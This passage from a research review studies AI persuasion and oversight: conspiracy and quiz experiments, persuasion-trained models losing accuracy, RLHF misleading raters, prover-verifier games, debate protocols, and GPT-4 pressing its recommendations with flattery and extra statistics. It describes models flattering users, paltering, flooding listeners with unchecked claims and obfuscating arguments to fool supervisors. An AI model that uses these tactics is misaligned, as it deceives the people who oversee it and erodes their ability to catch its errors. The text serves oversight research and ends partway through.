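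Facts can also overlap. Suppose five newspapers report that the owner made a suspicious phone call, and any one of these reports alone would double the odds of arson. A listener who treats the reports as independent will double the odds five times, multiplying them by 32. If all five newspapers relied on the same police officer, the odds should only double. The statement "five newspapers reported the call" is true whether or not the newspapers shared a source.

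A fact-checker who checks the persuader's claims one at a time will find them all true, because the fault lies in what the persuader left out. To notice the omission, the listener has to know something about warehouses, insurance or inspectors already, or think to ask. A good question can greatly weaken this kind of argument. If the listener asks how often the owner raises the insurance, a persuader who can't lie has to answer truthfully or avoid the question. But a supervisor working beyond their own expertise may not know which questions to ask.

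### Newer models

The fourth experiment tested four newer models with 1,272 people: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. The models had their developers' default safety settings, and their instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Costello and colleagues again found no consistent advantage for true claims over false ones. The exception was GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against a conspiracy theory when told to promote it.

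GPT-5.2's behaviour and the accuracy instruction in the third experiment both show that developers can give the truth an advantage. But the protection comes from the model, and listeners are as persuadable as before. This helps people who use a well-behaved chatbot, but it is much less useful to supervisors who have to find out whether a model is well behaved, because a model that had learned to mislead them might not follow an instruction to be accurate.

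### Where the truth did better

Very large shifts in belief, such as 40 points or more, were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, a difference that the average changes don't show. How much this matters depends on how sure a supervisor has to be. A supervisor who starts at 50 and accepts whatever seems more likely than not can be persuaded by a shift of a few points, and small shifts were as easy to produce for false claims as for true ones. If the same supervisor accepted a claim only at 90% confidence, the shift would have to be 40 points, and shifts that large were more common for true claims. This is a further reason to expect some benefit from strict standards.

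Corrections also worked. After hearing the case for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a second model that corrected it. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the conditions for correction were nearly ideal. The correction came within minutes, from a model that had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's instructions, and was tasked with rebutting each false claim. A misled supervisor usually has nobody available who knows that it happened, let alone which statements were false.

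Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against a theory had a large effect on these posts, while arguing for one had little. People may be embarrassed to promote a conspiracy theory even when they have started to believe it. If so, the advantage comes more from concern for reputation than from an ability to recognise false claims, and it might not carry over to a subject like software testing, where the false claim sounds respectable. It might also disappear when a supervisor's verdict is private, as a crowd worker's rating normally is.

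### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz answers can be marked true or false more reliably than conspiracy theories can. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions to compare AI with human persuaders who earned money for succeeding. The study first appeared as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

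In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and could earn a reward for accuracy. 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful.

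People chose Claude's assigned answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. Most of this 43-point gap comes from what people already knew. Those who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so they chose the right answer about 40 points more often than the wrong one without anybody arguing for either. Claude's effect is the difference between the choices of people who heard its arguments and those of people who worked alone. The researchers later ran a similar experiment with DeepSeek v3, using partly different questions.

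| Persuader | Correct answers when working alone | When the persuader argued for the right answer | When the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

The human persuaders raised accuracy when arguing for right answers exactly as much as they lowered it when arguing for wrong ones. Claude lowered accuracy slightly more than it raised it, though the difference is within the margin of error, and DeepSeek lowered it about twice as much as it raised it. These figures slightly understate the effect of arguing for right answers, because people working alone already got most of the questions right and had less room to improve than to get worse. Comparing odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) partly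 corrects for this. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.0 when it argued for the right answer and divided them by about 1.9 when it argued for the wrong one. The factors were 1.5 and 1.4 for the human persuaders, and 1.7 and 2.2 for DeepSeek. On this scale, Claude and the humans were close to symmetric, and DeepSeek was somewhat better at arguing for wrong answers.

When Claude argued for the right answer, people followed it 88.6% of the time but got only 82.4% of the questions right. The two figures should count the same choices, and so should match, which calls for some caution about the data. The accuracy figures are probably safer to use, since they also exist for the people who worked alone. If the higher figure were correct, Claude would have multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.3, and the truth would have had a moderate advantage. Jones and colleagues,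 whose questions were so hard that people were mostly guessing, also found no significant advantage for the truth in their first experiment.

More encouragingly, Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. It began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, with the loss concentrated in Claude's false claims. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers showed no significant decline. DeepSeek's results followed the same pattern, and the human persuaders' success didn't change. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI's arguments after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. When a quiz taker stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%.

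However, half of the persuaders' claims in this quiz were false, and many were on subjects that people knew something about, so people had many chances to catch the AI in a falsehood. A supervisor would have very few chances to catch an AI system that misled them once in a hundred answers, and only on questions they couldn't check.

### Expert debaters and the number of claims

Confidence may have contributed to Claude's success in the quiz. Claude used more words of extreme certainty than the humans did, such as "completely" and "totally", and these words were associated with greater persuasion. It also wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. Someone defending a wrong answer can do both as easily as someone defending a right one.

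*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives a different explanation, based on a comparison with much stronger human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues themselves, got about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They tried to change how much people agreed with positions on British public policy, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

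Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations, yet they still lost by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Here the AI used fewer words expressing extreme certainty than the humans did, so a confident style can't explain its lead. But it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

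Policy positions can't be scored as true or false, so this experiment can't measure a truth advantage directly, but it does provide evidence about the technique of making many claims. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%. The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Making many claims therefore looks like a symmetric technique, at least for a persuader who is willing to invent some of them. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new one arrives about every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them.

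This evidence is weaker than a direct test because the researchers did not vary accuracy at random, and slowing the AI down changed message length and conversation pace as well as the number of claims. AI also does not always persuade better than humans do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier comparisons of the two and found conflicting results, which it attributes largely to differences in context.

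### Short conversations with undecided strangers

None of these experiments closely resembles a supervisor's work, because the conversations lasted minutes and the persuader was a stranger. Five to ten months after the debating experiments, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters for elections and public opinion, but it is little reassurance about supervision, because a supervisor often gives a verdict within minutes of hearing the argument, and later doubts don't undo an approval. Regular contact with the persuader could build the kind of trust that Barnes worried about, or it could make people warier, as the quiz takers became.

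The conspiracy experiments deliberately excluded anyone with a firm opinion, so they are a fair model of a supervisor facing a question they can't answer unaided, but they provide little evidence about experts judging work in their own field. People taking the quiz weren't allowed to search the web or use other AI tools, so the results measure only how well people resist persuasion when they have nothing but the conversation to go on. Most supervisors can look things up, run tests or ask a colleague.

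Self-reported belief is another weak point. Some participants may have moved the slider out of politeness, or because they guessed what the researchers wanted. If politeness added 8 points in both directions of the first conspiracy experiment, the real changes would have been 5.6 and 4.1 points. The difference would still be 1.5 points, but it would be larger relative to the changes themselves. Politeness is less likely to explain the quiz results, because people lost money by accepting a wrong answer and still accepted many. The debating study also included an experiment with real money, in which an AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about three times as much as the fundraisers did.

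### How developers classify the risk

AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first framework had four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company rated each from "low" to "critical". According to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release a model with more than a medium risk.

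In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked in its *Preparedness Framework*. The revised version tracks three categories, and the company handles persuasion by other means: the Model Spec (its written statement of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may prevent a good deal of harm, but they mostly govern what users do and how the model ought to act, and none sets a level of persuasive ability at which a release would have to wait. Fortune found experts divided over the revised framework as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

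Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold exploratory.

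The latest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* appears to be 3.1, from April 2026. It keeps the manipulation threshold and adds lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch significant risks earlier, for some other dangers but not for manipulation. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

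Google's threshold also fits the problem of supervision poorly. The framework classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by people who exploit a model. For misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only when a model is released to outside users. A model that misled the company's own engineers about its work would count as misalignment, for which the framework has separate thresholds, including one for stealth and situational awareness. The framework also defines harmful manipulation by how much a model can change beliefs, without comparing true beliefs with false ones. A company could measure persuasion toward both with the same human participants if it gave the model claims already known to be true or false.

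OpenAI is revising its framework again, for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was on the way. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified the model under the April 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company contains, monitors and aligns its models during training and deployment.

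## What happens to an AI's arguments when it is rewarded for convincing people?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell a model which claim to argue for. A model can also become persuasive without this instruction, as a side effect of how its developer collects feedback. Barnes argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that this happens because a developer can train a model to convince people just by asking raters whether an answer convinced them, but needs experts who can check its explanations to train it to explain things correctly.

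### Cheap ratings and expensive checks

Suppose a developer is training a model to answer questions about household wiring. A crowd worker who earns $20 an hour needs two minutes to rate an answer, which costs about 67 cents. An electrician who earns $80 an hour needs half an hour to check it properly, which costs $40. The developer can buy 60 ratings for the price of one check.

Raters somewhat prefer right answers. Suppose they approve 60% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones when the model writes plainly, but 80% and 75% when it writes with great confidence. While the model still writes plainly, replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises approval by 25 percentage points, but this requires knowing more about the subject. The model can sound confident on any question, which raises approval by 20 points for right answers and 40 for wrong ones. Once it always sounds confident, being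 right adds only 5 points.

The truth advantage among raters is thus the model's incentive to be right, and a symmetric technique weakens that incentive. Nobody in this example wanted a misleading model. The developer bought the feedback it could afford, and the raters gave their honest opinions.

Barnes pointed out that what people say just after a conversation poorly predicts what they will believe later. This limits how well such feedback can train a model to change people's minds permanently, but their approval still counts in training even if the belief fades.

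### Models trained to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), trained models to persuade and measured the effect on their accuracy. Across three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, assessed 466,769 of the models' claims.

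The researchers tried two kinds of training on Llama, a family of models that anyone can download and modify. In the first, the models learned to imitate some of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. In the second, which is closer to training on human ratings, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive.

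Imitation did not significantly change persuasion, but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. The reward model increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made a small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At Barnes's suggested wage of $20 an hour, 56,283 ten-minute conversations would cost about $190,000, so many organisations could afford this kind of training.

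Training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. The most persuasive prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it reduced accuracy, especially in the most persuasive models. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. A listener therefore heard roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 and 2.

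A similar change occurred in an ordinary product update. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are probably the same size, so the difference most likely comes from training. OpenAI's methods aren't public, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training was responsible or whether the company noticed the change.

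Inaccuracy may be a by-product of this persuasiveness rather than its cause. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers got better evidence by comparing all the conditions in the study. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that a higher number of inaccurate claims increased persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model which packs in more and more information eventually runs out of facts it can state reliably.

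On this account, a reward for persuasion neither favours nor penalises falsehoods. If an invented statistic persuades as well as a real one, a model that has run out of real ones can invent more without losing reward. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average in their experiments was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Inaccurate claims would therefore rise from about one per conversation to nearly seven.

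### Training on ordinary ratings

Developers usually reward a model for answers that people approve of, not for changing political opinions, and the evidence on approval is more disputed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported that training on human ratings led evaluators to approve more wrong answers. Other researchers widely cited this as a harm of standard training.

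Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found serious flaws in the training set-up. In one of the two tasks, the model had to answer two-choice questions about a long story. The software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given any of the story, so it could reward arguments only for how they sounded.

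Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, replaced the original language model with a newer one and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment demonstrates it.

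In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defended the missing story as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either. This describes many supervisors reasonably well, but developers could do better if they tried. The repaired experiment suggests that training on ratings can make a model more accurate when whoever gives the reward can see the relevant evidence. A supervisor who judges work beyond their own expertise is closer to the position of the reward model that never saw the story.

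Feedback from ordinary users has already caused problems in a commercial product. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. The paper also cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's own beliefs. Such agreement, like flattery, is a symmetric technique. In 2021, Barnes had advised AI companies not to train on naive customer feedback, since this would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

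### Rewarding answers that can be checked

A developer with an answer key could ignore judges' opinions and reward only correct answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was sound, made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). A supervisor without the answer key would have no good way to tell this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

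Kirchner and colleagues therefore added a reward for being checkable. Their method is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. It runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score the right solutions above the wrong ones, using the answer key.
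3. The prover trains against the verifier's scores in one of two roles, assigned at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The new solutions, including wrong ones that fooled the verifier, go into the training material for the next verifier.

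Suppose a confident tone wins high scores in the first round. The sneaky prover will adopt it, the next verifier will be trained on many wrong solutions written in that tone, and the tone will stop earning a reward. Any technique that works equally well for correct and wrong solutions should lose its value in the same way. Features that a wrong solution can't easily copy, such as a chain of short steps that each follow visibly from the one before, keep their value. The game thus discourages symmetric techniques without anyone having to list them.

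The ideal result has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and the verifier accepts them all. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Together they give a truth advantage of 100 points, even against a persuader trained to eliminate it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game, in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as possible, has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real language models only approximate these conditions.

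The sneaky prover needed more training each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The contractors also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the model's solutions from before training, although the model had become considerably better at mathematics. Its improvement in mathematics was about half of what training for correctness alone had achieved, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax.

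People did not become harder to fool, however. The sneaky prover's errors grew subtler from round to round, and the contractors caught fewer of them, though this comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. The benefit to people came from the helpful prover's clearer solutions. A supervisor who receives a solution from an unknown model can't assume that the model had the helpful role.

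The method is also sensitive to the training setup. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The verifier also didn't consistently become harder to fool when the reward put more weight on staying in role. The researchers suspect that the prover developed a different style for each role, so the verifier could tell the roles apart without checking the mathematics.

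They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct. This is the closest parallel in their work to training on ratings. They ended each round once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the collapse in accuracy in later rounds. In another pilot study with the same weakness, the retraining did not measurably help human checkers.

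The method still needs an answer key, so it doesn't remove the expense that Barnes identified. Developers have many answer keys for school mathematics but few for safety plans. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model that learns to write checkable solutions in one subject will do so in others, but they trained on one set of problems and did not test this.

A follow-up method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reduces the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. It first trains a solver only to be right. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a weak verifier can check, while a sneaky version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. When the answer is wrong, a highly convincing rewrite earns less reward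 than a mildly convincing one, which discourages the translator from making the solver's mistakes more convincing.

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time and scored 56.9% on test problems, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method scored 22.3%, though part of that gap may be because they did not let the older method's prover reason before writing its solution. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and ran no tests with people, so it is unclear whether human supervisors would find the translations easier to check.

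### Persuasion without a request

Training can affect how often a model tries to persuade as well as how well it succeeds. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on persuasive material that covered only harmless topics. Afterward, the model was more inclined to try to persuade people on controversial and harmful topics without being asked. Adjusting a model's internal activity towards particular personality traits, without retraining it, did not reliably have this effect.

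This training had the model imitate persuasive text, which made the Llama models no more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how often a model attempts persuasion and the second concerns how well its attempts work. A developer who fine-tunes a model to sell kitchen equipment might therefore want to test how it discusses vaccines or its own safety.

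Supervisors can also trigger persuasion when they question a model's answers. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh, 2026) describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged all 4,339 of their prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its original conclusion. As they continued to question it, it used a still wider range of appeals.

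This is discouraging, because good questions are a useful defence against paltering. The problem also includes models that give way too easily, not just those that never do. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites several studies in which models changed their position under pressure. A supervisor can learn whether an answer is right by challenging the model only if it responds differently when it is wrong. If a model retracts 20% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, whether it retracts an answer is no evidence of whether that answer is right.

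The consulting study doesn't show how similarly GPT-4 defended right and wrong recommendations. Walsh doesn't report how often the disputed recommendations were wrong, and a model should defend the ones that were right. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes its behaviour to a design meant to encourage "adoption and stickiness", but conversation logs can't show which part of its training was responsible.

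The researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat and that companies use separate AI systems to criticise a model's output. Checking outside the chat helps because the model can't respond to the supervisor's doubts.

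## Does hearing two opposed AI systems help a judge find the truth?

A separate AI critic is most useful when it has a reason to look for real mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using competition to give it one. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

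Debate is meant to make persuasion work better for true claims than for false ones. Both debaters can sound confident and flatter the judge, so ideally these techniques cancel out. An opponent can also mention what a persuader leaves out. In the warehouse fire example, a second speaker would point out that the owner raises the insurance every spring. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

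### Narrowing a dispute to one point

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, says there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all but can test whether a single number is prime. Alice's opponent, Bob, asks her to split her total into primes below 500,000 and the rest. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, which add up to 78,498, so at least one of Alice's two figures must be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong one, and Alice splits her count for that half in the same way. After 20 splits, a single number is left. Alice says it is prime and Bob says it isn't, so the judge tests it.

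Practical disputes can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate over a large piece of AI-written code. The AI reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version the company runs.

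Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can make only quick checks can verify an answer that comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long.

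"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 74.4%, and to 88.9% when the lying program had to commit in advance to one wrong digit. Neither program could misreport a pixel, so the lying program could only palter, which means misleading with true information, and the honest program's choices helped the judge more than the lying program's choices hurt it.

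### Errors that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob always knows which half contains the error, but real opponents may not. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, in which dishonest debaters found several ways to win. The researchers could counter most of these tactics. For example, they made debaters state explicit claims to stop evasion. They also proposed countering ambiguous wording by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which could not adapt its meaning to what happened later in the debate.

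They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but the argument has so many steps that neither can find the faulty one. Suppose a number is the product of two primes so large that neither debater can find them. Both know from a quick test that the number has factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims: there are no factors below a certain value and none above it. Bob knows that one of these is false but can't tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits the claim again, and Bob will probably end up disputing a true statement.

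The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Suppose one argument has 1,000 correct steps and another has 999 correct steps and one wrong one. In both cases, an opponent says there is an error but can't point to it. A judge who checks 100 steps at random will find no error in the honest argument, and 90% of the time will find none in the false one either.

Barnes and Christiano thought that such arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had studied. They also suggest that expertise may not help, because an expert often knows an answer through experience and concepts that a layperson lacks. The argument that convinced the expert is then different from the one a layperson can follow, and the expert may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in the latter.

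### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier task. Alice, the "prover", breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the "estimator", only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one on which she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate it in the same way. At the end, a human judge rules on one small claim. Apart from an initial reward for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, Alice earns points only by correctly predicting the direction of his errors.

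Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of ten smaller claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the error among ten even smaller claims in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of these errors, so she gains very little from obfuscation. The researchers prove that Bob can do this on average with computing power comparable to Alice's, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts.

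But Bob can also defeat an honest argument by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. Alice can be sure of winning only with a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion still holds despite small errors about its parts. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, nearly a quarter of those positive studies could be flawed and the majority would still favour the drug. A proof with 1,000 essential steps isn't stable, so the protocol would reject it even if it were correct. Some of the protection against false claims therefore comes from a stricter threshold that also excludes some true claims.

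The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by how the researchers had defined stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the method for other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work was impressive but didn't solve the examples in her original post. She had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and a method that rejects both doesn't provide it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many real questions have stable arguments, and they had not yet designed a way to train AI systems with the method.

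### Two advisers compared with one

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half of the time and the wrong answer the other half, and the judge doesn't know which. With two possible answers, the judges' accuracy gives the truth advantage directly:

truth advantage = 2 × accuracy − 100

If judges are right in 70% of debates, the debater with the right answer wins 70% of the time and the debater with the wrong answer wins 30%. The gap between these rates is a truth advantage of 40 percentage points. The same calculation works for consultancy. As in the quiz experiments, part of this advantage may come from what judges already knew.

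The earliest experiments had no consultancy condition and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed people one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw only extracts and had a few minutes with the story, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The judges could look things up for themselves, so the debaters may have had little to add.

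In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed the story to the debaters but not to the judges. Debate then led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with the earlier failures.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story from the judges and used AI models as debaters and consultants. The models could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were real. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no adviser, so the truth advantage was 76 points in debate and 56 in consultancy. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

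Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by having a model write up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues later did much the same with Llama. With AI judges, more persuasive consultants made verdicts less accurate, because the extra persuasiveness helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. In debate, more persuasive advisers made verdicts more accurate, and the truth advantage grew.

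Arithmetic explains part of this difference. A perfectly persuasive consultant wins whether it is right or wrong, so the judge is right half the time and the truth advantage is zero. Two debaters can't both win, so making both more persuasive doesn't have to erase the truth advantage. But these judges also had quotations that neither debater could fake, and supervisors often lack such evidence.

### Judges with strong opinions

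A supervisor may already have an opinion about the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either one or two advisers. OpenAI's GPT-4o played all the advisers and had access to relevant sources.

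Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultant was almost equally persuasive whether its assigned answer was right or wrong. The share of judges who agreed with it rose by 22 points (from 61.9% to 83.9%) when the answer was right and by 23.5 points (from 39.1% to 62.6%) when it was wrong.

Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63% to 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. Debate therefore had a clear lead of 15.2 points over consultancy among mainstream judges, but its 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance. When a consultant wrongly challenged a correct first answer, mainstream judges gave up the answer in 60% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Sceptics were almost as willing as mainstream judges to accept a valid correction (72% against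 78%), so their wariness seems to have been useful, although each of these figures comes from fewer than 80 sessions.

### Human and AI judges

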